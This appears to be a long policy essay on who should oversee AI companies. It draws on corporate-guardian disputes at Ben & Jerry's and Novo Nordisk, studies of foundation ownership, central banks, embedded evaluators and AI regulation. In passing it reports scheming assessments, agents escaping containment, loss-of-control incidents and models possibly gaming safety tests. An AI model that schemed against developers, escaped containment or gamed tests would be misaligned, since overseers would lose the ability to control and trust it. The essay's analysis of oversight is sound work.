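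On 19 July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's license when it expired at the end of 2022. The announcement also said the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The chief executive had added that promise against the board's wishes, and the board told NBC News that the promise did not reflect its position. Zinger had 17 months' notice that he would lose the license, but neither he nor his customers could tell what would replace it.

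Fried and Reiter argue that the directors went beyond their mandate, because a boycott was not among the 11 priorities and taking a side in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict was not nonpartisan. The directors maintained that the decision fell within their responsibility for the mission and the brand. Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. The paper relies heavily on court documents that others can check, but his involvement is a reason to be cautious about its judgment of who was at fault.

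### How much did the dispute cost Unilever?

Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that Unilever's shares fell 8% in the first week and more than a fifth over six months, cutting the company's value by $20 billion to $26 billion. Fried and Reiter put the loss soon after the announcement at almost $10 billion.

Neither figure measures what the license decision cost. Unilever published disappointing results three days after the announcement, and a news report that Fried and Reiter cite linked the fall in its shares to rising commodity prices. Isolating the boycott's effect would require comparing Unilever's shares with those of similar companies in the days before the results came out, which Fried and Reiter don't report doing. The fall over six months is even weaker evidence, because much else happened to Unilever in that time.

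The same problem applies to the departure of Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, who announced in September 2022 that he would retire. The activist investor Nelson Peltz had urged him to end the boycott and later joined Unilever's board. But Jope had also failed to buy GSK's consumer health business, and the fund manager Terry Smith had criticized him for neglecting performance in general.

Other consequences are easier to trace to the dispute. At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell their Unilever securities. New York's fund held $111 million of shares, and Gioino puts the states' total at almost $1 billion, less than 1% of Unilever's value of about $150 billion. Zinger sued, Ben & Jerry's faced two class actions in Israel, and the Israeli competition authority opened an investigation. Some of Unilever's investors also sued, but a court dismissed their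 case. The directors clearly caused Unilever a great deal of legal and political trouble, but whether they cost it billions of dollars is much less certain.

### Did the directors achieve the opposite of what they wanted?

In June 2022 Unilever settled Zinger's lawsuit by giving him the Ben & Jerry's business in Israel and the territories, with the rights to the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names, so he no longer needed anyone to renew his license. The directors had tried to end the sales but provoked Unilever into making them permanent. This outcome is Fried and Reiter's best evidence of double trouble.

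The directors did gain something. Zinger did not get the English trademarks. The board sued Unilever over the transfer, and in a settlement that December Unilever agreed to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers and give $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups. Unilever later set the almond payments at $2 million a year for at least ten years. A director who mainly wanted to help Palestinians or protest publicly might consider this a partial success. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that taking a stand may have mattered more to the directors than ending the sales.

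In November 2024 Ben & Jerry's independent board sued Unilever again, accusing it of blocking donations and social media posts. Unilever had already announced that it would separate its ice cream brands into a new company, Magnum, which it did in December 2025. Unilever said it wanted to win back shareholders' confidence. Fried and Reiter suspect that it also wanted to be rid of the board.

Magnum quickly imposed a nine-year limit on directors' service, which forced out Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. The former directors challenged the changes in court in early 2026. If the changes stand, an owner could have removed these directors all along by rewriting the bylaws, so they were less secure than Fried and Reiter implied by calling them "fully insulated."

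### When the mission depends on profit

The Hershey Company, the American chocolate maker, also has a controlling owner with a mission. A charitable trust that supports a school holds about 80% of the votes, and its trustees choose their own successors. However, the school depends on income from the company, so trustees who let Hershey sacrifice its profits would be failing the pupils. The trustees therefore have a duty to pursue much the same aim as other shareholders. They may still have personal preferences, but Fried and Reiter expect any conflict to be mild.

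The same is largely true of Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has more than 25% of the shares but more than 70% of the votes. Its purposes are to give the company a stable basis for its business and research, and to support medical research and humanitarian causes. It depends on the company's dividends to fund almost all of this.

In 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation used its votes to replace most of Novo Nordisk's board. The company had fallen behind its American rival Eli Lilly, and its shares had lost 56% of their value in a year, according to *Novo chairman to step down in board rift over pace of change* (Hipwell and Parker, 2025). It had already replaced its chief executive. The directors then proposed adding some new members while keeping continuity, but the Foundation wanted more extensive change and did not want to wait for the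 annual meeting in March (Novo Nordisk Foundation, 2025).

The chair, Helge Lund, the vice chair and five independent directors stepped down. In a statement printed by Pharmaceutical Executive (2025), the board said it had taken into account that the Foundation held a majority of the votes. Nordic Life Science's *New members elected to Novo Nordisk's Board of Directors* reports that on 14 November, 24 days after the dispute became public, shareholders elected the Foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, to chair the company's board too. Sørensen, who had run the company from 2000 to 2016, said the disagreement was about "speed and scope". Investors had long known that the Foundation controlled Novo Nordisk, but the scale of the change surprised some. One told Hipwell and Parker that he could not recall such a large shake-up in nearly 20 years.

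The Foundation therefore replaced seven of 12 directors without a staff revolt, whereas OpenAI's board had failed to remove an executive. However, the Foundation was supporting the new chief executive and trying to restore growth, so managers and investors had little reason to resist. The episode shows that a mission-driven owner with enough votes can act quickly, but not what would have happened if the Foundation had wanted to keep a profitable drug off the market.

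### What studies of foundation-owned companies found

Foundations control many companies in northern Europe, so researchers can study more than a few famous cases. In *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) followed 394 foundation-owned companies in Denmark from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with tens of thousands of others. They estimated that 30% of the foundation-owned companies would survive for more than 40 years, versus 10% of the others.

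Part of this gap arises because founders usually donate established businesses, so the weakest companies fail before a foundation could own them. Foundation-owned companies were also less likely than others to close or merge in any given year, but not significantly less likely than family-owned ones. Long survival may therefore depend more on having a committed owner than on that owner being a foundation.

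Thomsen and colleagues found that foundation-owned companies lost fewer managers each year than other companies, after adjusting for differences between them. The unadjusted number was higher only because foundation-owned companies had more managers. The advantage disappeared after a year of financial losses, when foundation-owned companies lost more managers than family-owned ones. The data do not distinguish resignations from dismissals, but they suggest that foundations are not lenient with managers who lose money. The study did not address whether foundations are equally strict with managers who endanger the public.

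Foundation-owned companies also seem to be at least as profitable as others. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) studied 296 listed companies in many countries from 2001 to 2020, 97 of them foundation-owned. The foundation-owned companies had an annual return on assets 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points higher than comparable companies. In a separate comparison, listed foundation-owned companies were less profitable and invested less than unlisted ones, perhaps because outside shareholders wanted quicker results.

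Founders may be more likely to give a foundation a company with good prospects, and ownership changes so rarely that it is hard to separate cause from effect. Schröder and Thomsen therefore conclude only that foundation ownership is competitive, not that it is better. *Foundation ownership and firm growth*, however, found that companies tended to have lower sales growth after a transfer to a foundation.

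Foundations paid for much of this research. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) disclosed in *Corrigendum* that nine foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, had helped fund the Danish study, and that several also supported the work on listed companies. Thomsen urges caution because many studies have few observations, in an article for Carlsbergfondet, the foundation behind the brewer Carlsberg. He roughly estimates that the world has only 4,300 independent foundation-owned companies.

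*Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, by Hansmann and Thomsen, found that foundation-owned companies performed better when the foundation's board kept more distance from the company's managers. An early version of the study, described in Tinbergen Institute's *ACLE Law & Economics Seminars Amsterdam* (2012), covered 121 Danish companies from 2003 to 2008. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest this is because a distant board receives information framed much as it would be for an outside owner. Anthropic's trustees, who do not sit on the company's board, have more of this distance than the OpenAI Foundation's directors, most of whom do. But the study measured economic performance, and a distant board might judge profits well and still lack the knowledge to judge a dangerous model.

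### Does the case against guardians hold?

Fried and Reiter have only three companies as examples, and one of them, Anthropic, has had no public crisis. They admit that guardians might work well elsewhere, even indefinitely. Ben & Jerry's went 20 years without an open conflict. Fried told Gioino that those 20 years are a reason for worry, because a structure has to work with successors nobody can foresee. His point applies to Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's Foundation directors, who also choose their own successors, and equally to founders with lasting control.

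It is also doubtful that OpenAI suffered double trouble. Altman's dismissal certainly put investors' money at risk, but the employee share sale soon afterwards valued the company at far more than the year before, so investors who kept their stakes did very well. Fried and Reiter are careful to write that guardians "endangered or harmed" investors, and only "endangered" clearly applies to OpenAI.

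The other half of the claim is that the directors made OpenAI less safe. Altman returned, and researchers who cared about safety later left. But Murati, whom Fried and Reiter name as one of those researchers, had complained about Altman's management, and the outside law firm did not think the directors had acted out of concern about product safety. Nobody knows how safe OpenAI would have been if the directors had done nothing, or if it had never had guardians. Without guardians, the states would have had no nonprofit control to preserve in 2025, and OpenAI's safety committee might not have its present powers.

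Ben & Jerry's is therefore the only fairly clear example, and the problem there may have been how power was divided more than the directors' independence. The directors could refuse to renew a license, but Unilever controlled the business and could give it to the licensee. Directors with more power might have ended the sales, at a higher cost to Unilever, while directors with less power might never have tried.

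### What an override gives investors and takes from guardians

Fried and Reiter expect any company that appoints guardians in the future to copy Anthropic and let a supermajority of shareholders remove them. They think guardians who know this will avoid decisions that nearly all shareholders would oppose. They also expect shareholders to leave the guardians alone when humanity is really in danger, partly from fear of public criticism or government action.

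The override protects investors only to the extent that it weakens the guardians, as an invented example shows. Suppose that using the override would cost shareholders $1 billion in bad publicity, lawsuits and stricter regulation. Guardians could then impose a delay costing $0.5 billion, because removing them would be more expensive than waiting, but they could not ban a product worth $2 billion. If the override became easier to use and cost only $0.3 billion, shareholders would lose at most $0.3 billion from any one decision, but the guardians could no longer impose the delay.

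Real shareholders may care about more than the value of their shares in the company. Some would accept a loss to prevent a disaster, and those with savings across the whole economy would be harmed by one themselves. But they would first have to agree that the danger was real. In a dispute over a 1% risk, shareholders voting on the matter would have a financial reason to believe the company's more reassuring estimate.

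The effect of an override also depends on who holds the votes. Unilever owned all of Ben & Jerry's, so an override would have let it dismiss the directors whenever it liked, making the promise it gave in 2000 worthless. At Anthropic, outside investors can't use the override without the founders, so it gives the public shareholders who bought in November less reassurance than Fried and Reiter suggested in May, before the listing.

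### What carries over to AI companies

Fried and Reiter count investors' losses as one half of a failure, but they accept that a loss can be justified if the guardians advance their mission. This matters especially for AI. If a safety committee stops a model that might have helped someone attack a hospital, the company's shares may fall, but the public may still be much better off. The benefit would also be hard to see, because it would be an attack that didn't happen. A falling share price is therefore poor evidence that AI guardians have done too much.

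For the same reason, the good financial results of foundation-owned companies are weak evidence about safety. A foundation that let an AI company release every model immediately might look like an excellent owner in those studies. *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* (2025), which is closer to the question of harm to outsiders, found that listed foundation-owned companies scored higher on environmental and social measures and committed to larger emissions cuts after the Paris climate agreement. This suggests that such owners can care about people outside the company without giving up competitive profits, but cutting emissions is very different from holding back a company's most valuable product.

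The most directly applicable lesson from Ben & Jerry's is that a company can get around a veto. Unilever got around the directors' decision on the license by transferring the business. An AI company's managers could try something similar by licensing a blocked model to a partner or selling the unit that built it. The OpenAI Foundation could veto some such deals, while Anthropic's trustees would have to rely on the directors they elected.

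## Can oversight be both independent and predictable?

Overseers can be free to reach any decision while following published rules about when they decide, what evidence they examine and how they announce the result. Central banks have worked roughly this way for decades.

### How central banks do it

In Britain, the government sets an inflation target of 2%, and a nine-member committee at the Bank of England chooses the interest rate it thinks will meet the target. The committee announces the dates of its eight regular meetings well in advance and publishes its reasons and its members' votes with each decision. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the Bank's governor must explain why in an open letter. Ministers can't tell the committee how to vote, although the Treasury may give the Bank orders in an extreme economic emergency.

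Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993). Those with more independent central banks had lower and steadier inflation, with no measurable loss of growth. The economist Adam Posen objected that independence might not be the cause, because a powerful financial industry that dislikes inflation could produce both the independence and the low inflation.

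Following one country over time avoids some of this problem. Refet Gürkaynak, Andrew Levin and Eric Swanson (2010) found that investors' expectations of inflation many years ahead moved with economic news before the Bank of England gained its independence in 1997, but barely moved afterwards. Taking interest rate decisions away from politicians seems to have made long-run inflation easier for investors to predict.

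Central banks can work toward a numerical target partly because statisticians publish inflation every month and a committee that sets the wrong rate can usually correct it at the next meeting. An AI company's overseers would mostly lack these advantages. The danger of an AI model is harder to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for testing whether powerful systems would try to escape human control, and that training may simply have taught models to do well on the existing tests. A catastrophe might also be irreversible. The example of central banks therefore supports fixed procedures for AI oversight more than a fixed numerical target.

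### What the procedure would contain

A company could start by publishing a list of events that trigger a review. These might include a test result showing hacking ability above a set level, a plan to sell a new model, and any escape by AI agents from the systems meant to contain them. These events should start a review without deciding its outcome. If a test score automatically banned a model, managers would have a reason to choose easier tests, and overseers could do nothing about a model that scored just below the cutoff but worried them for other reasons.

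The review needs a deadline, and the rules have to cover what happens if the overseers miss it. Treating a missed deadline as approval would let managers get a product approved by supplying the evidence late, while treating it as refusal would let the overseers block a product without giving a reason. One solution is to start a 30-day review period only when the overseers have received all the evidence on a published list, and to let them extend it once, by 30 days, if they explain why in writing.

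Overseers need small powers as well as large ones. Before dismissing Altman in 2023, for example, OpenAI's directors could have required staff to send them the safety approval records directly. Listing the powers in order of severity makes the smaller steps normal, so that using one doesn't look like the start of an attempt to oust the chief executive. Overseers should still be free to skip steps when the danger is urgent.

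Written reasons would have helped in 2023 too. The company and its overseers need the full reasons, while customers can have a shorter version that leaves out anything useful to criminals. Over several years, customers would learn from even the short versions what kinds of evidence usually lead to a delay.

Before dismissing a chief executive, the overseers need a successor who has already agreed to serve and to defend the decision. Customers don't have to know the successor's name, and disclosing it might set that person against the chief executive. It would be enough for customers to know that the overseers have chosen someone and reconsider the choice every year.

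Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers. This matters because the committee's authority depends on what counts as a safety decision, and lawyers who take instructions from management are poorly suited to advise on that. Independent staff would cost very little by the industry's standards. Twenty analysts and lawyers at $1 million each would cost $20 million a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi, or more than $20 million every three hours.

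Secure terms protect overseers from losing their seats over an unpopular decision. A single term of five or six years, with removal only for misconduct or incapacity, would protect Anthropic's trustees better than their present one-year terms, but would also keep a mediocre overseer in place for longer. The company's owner must not be able to change this guarantee alone, as Magnum did when it imposed term limits on Ben & Jerry's directors.

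Customers would probably benefit most from a promise to keep the existing model running. A company could agree not to retire a model until its replacement has passed review and been on sale for 90 days. Running the old model would use computing power that the company might want for something else, and the promise would need an exception for an old model that turned out to be dangerous.

### What each intervention costs customers

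Companies publish few notice periods for safety decisions, so the entries for notice and disruption in this table are rough judgments.

| Intervention | Usual notice to customers | Disruption to customers | Risk it can address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for data | None needed | None, unless the launch slips | Missing or misleading evidence |
| Delaying a release | Often little, because launch dates are rarely firm | Low, if the old model keeps running | Misuse or bad behavior that tests reveal before launch |
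| Restricting access | Days or weeks if planned, none during an attack | Moderate, and severe for users who need the blocked ability | Misuse by certain users or of certain abilities |
| Withdrawing a live model | Often 60 days or more for an ordinary retirement, perhaps none in an emergency | High | Dangers that come to light after release |
| Pausing training | Usually none, and customers may learn of it afterward | Very low at first, though later models arrive late | Loss of control during development, or theft of an unreleased model |
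| Dismissing the chief executive | Usually none | Low with an accepted successor, potentially severe without one | Dishonesty, or refusal to follow safety rules |

Overseers hardly disrupt dependable service when they ask for data or pause training. The company and its investors bear most of the cost of a pause, since existing models keep working. According to Cotra, both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their training in 2026 to improve safety. Pausing is also the most direct response to one of the gravest risks, losing control of unreleased systems, which is Christiano's main worry.

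Of all oversight decisions, withdrawing a live model conflicts most with dependable service. Suppose a model already in use turns out to be good at attacking power stations, and an attack would do $100 billion of damage. Suppose also that withdrawing it immediately would cost customers $3 billion more than withdrawing it with 60 days' notice. Immediate withdrawal is better only if the chance of an attack during those 60 days is above 3%.

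A restriction can be better than either option. If the company could block only the model's hacking ability, this might remove 90% of the risk and cost customers $0.3 billion. If the chance of an attack were otherwise 3%, the expected damage during the notice period would fall from $3 billion to $0.3 billion. Including the cost to customers, the total expected cost would be $0.6 billion.

Dismissing the chief executive is harder to judge, because the disruption depends on how the staff react and the dismissal does nothing directly about a dangerous model.

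### Assessors inside the company

Overseers can use these powers well only if they know what is happening in the company. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with access close to that of the company's own staff. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR company computers, office space and access to internal systems similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and report their conclusions.

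METR's team can't see customers' data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories it defined in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

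Anthropic compared METR's team to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. There is good evidence that close supervision of banks works. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, 2020) compares the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which receive more attention from supervisors, with similar banks that receive less. The banks that received more attention made safer loans, but they did not grow more slowly or earn less.

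Supervisors can also find problems and fail to get them fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had not done enough to make the bank act.

METR has even less power than those supervisors, because it can't fine Anthropic or order it to do anything. Anthropic also chose METR, whereas a bank doesn't choose its examiners. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience. He expects six people to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

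His concern is realistic. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgment than people. METR does have one advantage in that, unlike bank examiners, it doesn't have to keep most of its findings secret.

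An earlier METR investigation, separate from the new arrangement, gives some idea of how well publication works. METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its best estimate was that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could share its main conclusions freely but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

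Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and would have shown competitors how to go faster, increasing the risks METR was worried about. This is a fair reason to withhold the details from the public, but not from a second group of experts who could check METR's reasoning in confidence.

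### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether training has encouraged models to work secretly against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

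Altman promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read Slack, the messaging service OpenAI's employees use. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that there were no standards yet for such work, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

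The limits on publication vary by evaluator. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, including the kind involved in the July attack.

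OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI had already said in September that developers should get time to fix problems first. A delay is sensible when a report describes a weakness that criminals could use. Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often give the maker 90 days, then publish whether or not the flaw is fixed. A similar limit would stop a company from delaying publication indefinitely.

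Other companies should copy one feature of Transluce's agreement with OpenAI. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and can take complaints about access directly to the committee. Transluce can investigate but can't stop anything, so this arrangement informs people who can halt a release. Anthropic's trustees would benefit from the same kind of report.

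None of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, as thezvi points out. Such a check would be one of the most useful things an evaluator could do in a system that depends on published procedures, because outsiders otherwise have to take the company's word that it followed them.

### Dangers that the rules don't foresee

A published list of triggers covers only the dangers someone foresaw. For example, a rule based on test scores would not have helped OpenAI's staff see the importance of the messages agents exchanged before the July attack.

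A duty to report anything surprising would cover such cases, but it would also produce many reports. California's attorney general has called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control at OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If every incident automatically stopped all testing, employees would have a strong reason not to report incidents. It would be better to make reporting automatic and let the overseers decide whether to stop testing.

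Some emergencies leave no time for notice. On 3 March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the Federal Reserve cut interest rates two weeks before its next scheduled meeting and explained its decision the same day. Under a similar emergency rule at an AI company, any two members of the safety committee could order an immediate halt. They would give the company written reasons within a day and publish a summary within a week. The halt would end after 14 days unless the full committee renewed it. Customers would still get no warning, but they would know who could order a halt and when to expect more information.

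### When a company rewrites its own rules

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required stronger safeguards at each higher level. It covered dangers such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon. Anthropic promised to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it had a model at ASL-3, so that it would have rules for a more dangerous model before building one.

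In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of breaking a promise in its 2023 policy. Anthropic replied that this policy was outdated, because an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It later added that the current policy defined the capabilities that would require ASL-4. But the current policy still lacked the detailed "warning sign evaluations" the company had originally promised. The change was also easy to miss, because Anthropic discussed it in a marked-up document linked from its list of revisions rather than in the list itself.

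Anthropic had a reasonable case for changing the rule. Its staff wrote the first version before they knew what the more advanced tests should look like, and it would be foolish to keep using a bad test just because an old document required it. The timing is harder to defend. Eight days before the release, Anthropic had also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by some employees with access to the systems that handle its models. Outsiders have little reason to rely on a company's other requirements if it relaxes one shortly before having to meet it.

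The largest change came in February 2026. Anthropic had promised to stop training a model if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. The new version of its policy separated what the company would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and dropped the firm promise to stop alone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone if competitors carried on. Anthropic instead promised regular public reports on risk, with outside review of some of them.

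Kaplan's argument is strongest when several rivals are equally advanced. But the original promise was valuable because it applied when stopping would be expensive. thezvi similarly read Anthropic's prospectus as accepting embedded evaluators, and a slowdown only if the rest of the industry joined in.

The risk reports have at least given outsiders claims to check. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI automating research, and expected Anthropic to revise the report. In the next report, in August, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold at which AI would speed up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thought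 they might already have crossed the threshold. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that they appeared to have crossed it.

METR published its review on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. METR's criticism may have hastened the announcement, but McCandlish had already said that the company would soon report where it stood. Under the policy, Anthropic plans to have stronger protections against model theft and close monitoring of its AI development in place by the time it reaches the threshold, but it doesn't have to stop development.

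Companies need to be able to correct their safety rules, but they could do so more predictably. Anthropic could let stricter rules take effect immediately but looser ones only after 90 days' public notice, and never apply looser rules to a model already in training. Customers and evaluators would then have time to object before a looser rule applied. The 2024 version of the company's safety policy let the board change it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, without the trust's consent. If the trust had to consent to any looser rule, including any change to the notice period, managers and directors could not remove the protection on their own.

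## Should the power to stop an AI company lie outside it?

Even if Anthropic's managers needed the trustees' consent to loosen a safety rule, the rule would bind only Anthropic. OpenAI and Google could sell a similar model while Anthropic waited. A government could make all of them wait, which is the main argument for giving someone outside the company the power to stop a release.

### Why waiting costs less when everyone has to

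In an invented example, two rival AI companies each have a new model ready and could spend three more months testing it. If both release now, each earns $1 billion. If only one waits, it earns $0.2 billion and its rival earns $1.6 billion, because many customers sign with the first company to offer the new abilities. If both wait, each earns $0.9 billion.

A company that expects its rival to release would lose $0.8 billion by waiting. If it expects its rival to wait, it can gain $0.7 billion by releasing. Both therefore release, although waiting together would have cost them only $0.1 billion each. They would find it hard to solve this with a private agreement, because agreeing to hold back products could violate competition law, and either company could break the agreement. A law requiring the tests would assure each company that the other was waiting too.

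Anthropic's recent decisions fit this pattern. The Greek technology site InfoCom reports that the company postponed the first stage of training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, to protect the model better against theft and improve its behavior. It also plans to try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on its successors. But Dario Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. The difference suggests Anthropic thinks it could wait that much longer if its rivals had to do the same.

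A national law still does not bind foreign rivals. Amodei thinks American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the plan. A 90-day wait could use up a quarter to half of that lead, and the next model would need another. Amodei therefore also wants to block shipments of advanced chips to China.

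The other argument for outside authority is about who should make such decisions. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, testified that decisions with such high stakes for the public should not rest with one chief executive. Trustees who choose their own successors only partly solve this problem, since the public can't remove them either.

### A corporate judge's case for regulation

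Strine (2025), in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, argues that only outside rules can reliably keep companies from using AI in harmful ways. Leo Strine was Chief Justice of Delaware, whose courts decide many of the most important disputes about how American companies govern themselves, so he might be expected to trust boards more than most people do.

Strine points to companies that sold tobacco, asbestos, leaded gasoline and opioids for profit and left other people with much of the damage. He argues that companies pay out profits every year, and that investors have often recovered all their money from companies that never paid for the harm they did. He therefore calls it nonsense to claim, as some legal scholars do, that shareholders profit only after a company has met its obligations to everyone else. He compares the market to a badly refereed soccer match, in which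 even the cleanest players commit fouls by the second half.

Strine's main remedy is liability. At first, he would make a company pay for the harm its AI causes even if the victim can't prove carelessness. If the company had put the AI in a subsidiary with no money, the claim would pass up the chain of owners to one that could pay and, as a last resort, to individual investors.

This would help someone if a bank's AI wrongly refused them a loan. It would help less after a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth, because no court could realistically collect the rest from millions of shareholders, many of whom might have sold their shares by then. Strine's history is a good argument for outside rules in general, but a weaker one for letting an official block a particular model.

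### What existing law can stop

State attorneys general supervise the charity that controls OpenAI, but they would need a court order to halt a release. No charity controls Anthropic, so its releases aren't subject to this kind of supervision.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers both companies. Since January 2026 it has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, as Tam explains in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028.

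SB 53 gives California no power to stop a release. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, but Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026 averaged about $1 million every eight minutes. The law is more useful for the evidence it brings out, because a published framework lets staff, customers and courts compare what a company promised with what it did.

The European Union has gone further with its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily sign to show they are complying with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign the safety chapter promise to assess severe risks before they sell a model and not to go ahead if the risks are unacceptable.

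The code cannot stop a developer, but the Act behind it gives the European Commission some power to do so. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers don't need the Commission's approval before a launch, however, so it would usually act after Europeans had begun using the model.

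Anthropic supported the American state laws but wrote in June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that transparency was no longer enough. A few days later, the federal government took two of Anthropic's models off the market.

### The withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to let the government review their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. According to California Insider, the review would assess a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. If the model was capable enough, the company and the government would choose "trusted partners" to receive it early and strengthen their defenses. The order explicitly made participation voluntary. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that Trump could not lawfully have required such a review without a statute authorizing it.

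Ten days later, the Commerce Department acted in another way, by imposing export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and on Fable 5, the version of Mythos open to the public. The Brennan Center (2026) called the measure a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Fable.

Export controls normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad, but American rules can also treat giving the technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. An AI company usually doesn't know its users' nationalities, so a ban on foreign users can force it to cut off everyone. Anthropic withdrew both models and did not restore them until 1 July.

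The government cited security as its reason. LawAI, a legal research institute, noted disagreement about how serious the vulnerability behind the decision was. Anthropic maintained that officials had tested the model with the company and assured it that the model was safe. According to the Cato Institute (2026), the government then justified the controls with verbal evidence, and nobody reported an evaluation led by experts.

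Cato is a libertarian think tank that generally opposes regulation, but LawAI, which wants a federal system for dangerous models, made much the same complaint. It said the government had rushed to use powers never designed for frontier AI, possibly unlawfully, and had given the company no due process. The officials may still have been right about the danger, but outsiders can't judge that without seeing the evidence.

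Customers lost access to the models for 19 days, without the 60 days' notice they could expect before a model's ordinary retirement. Cato pointed out that the White House had not previously treated export controls as a tool for this purpose, so the industry had no reason to expect them.

The harm was probably modest, because the models were too new for many businesses to depend on them, and the controls did not cover Anthropic's older models. But a company that had just moved its work to Fable had to move it back without knowing for how long. Foreign customers also learned that the US government could cut off their access specifically, which a European bank would have to consider before relying on any American model.

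### A voluntary system that companies can't refuse

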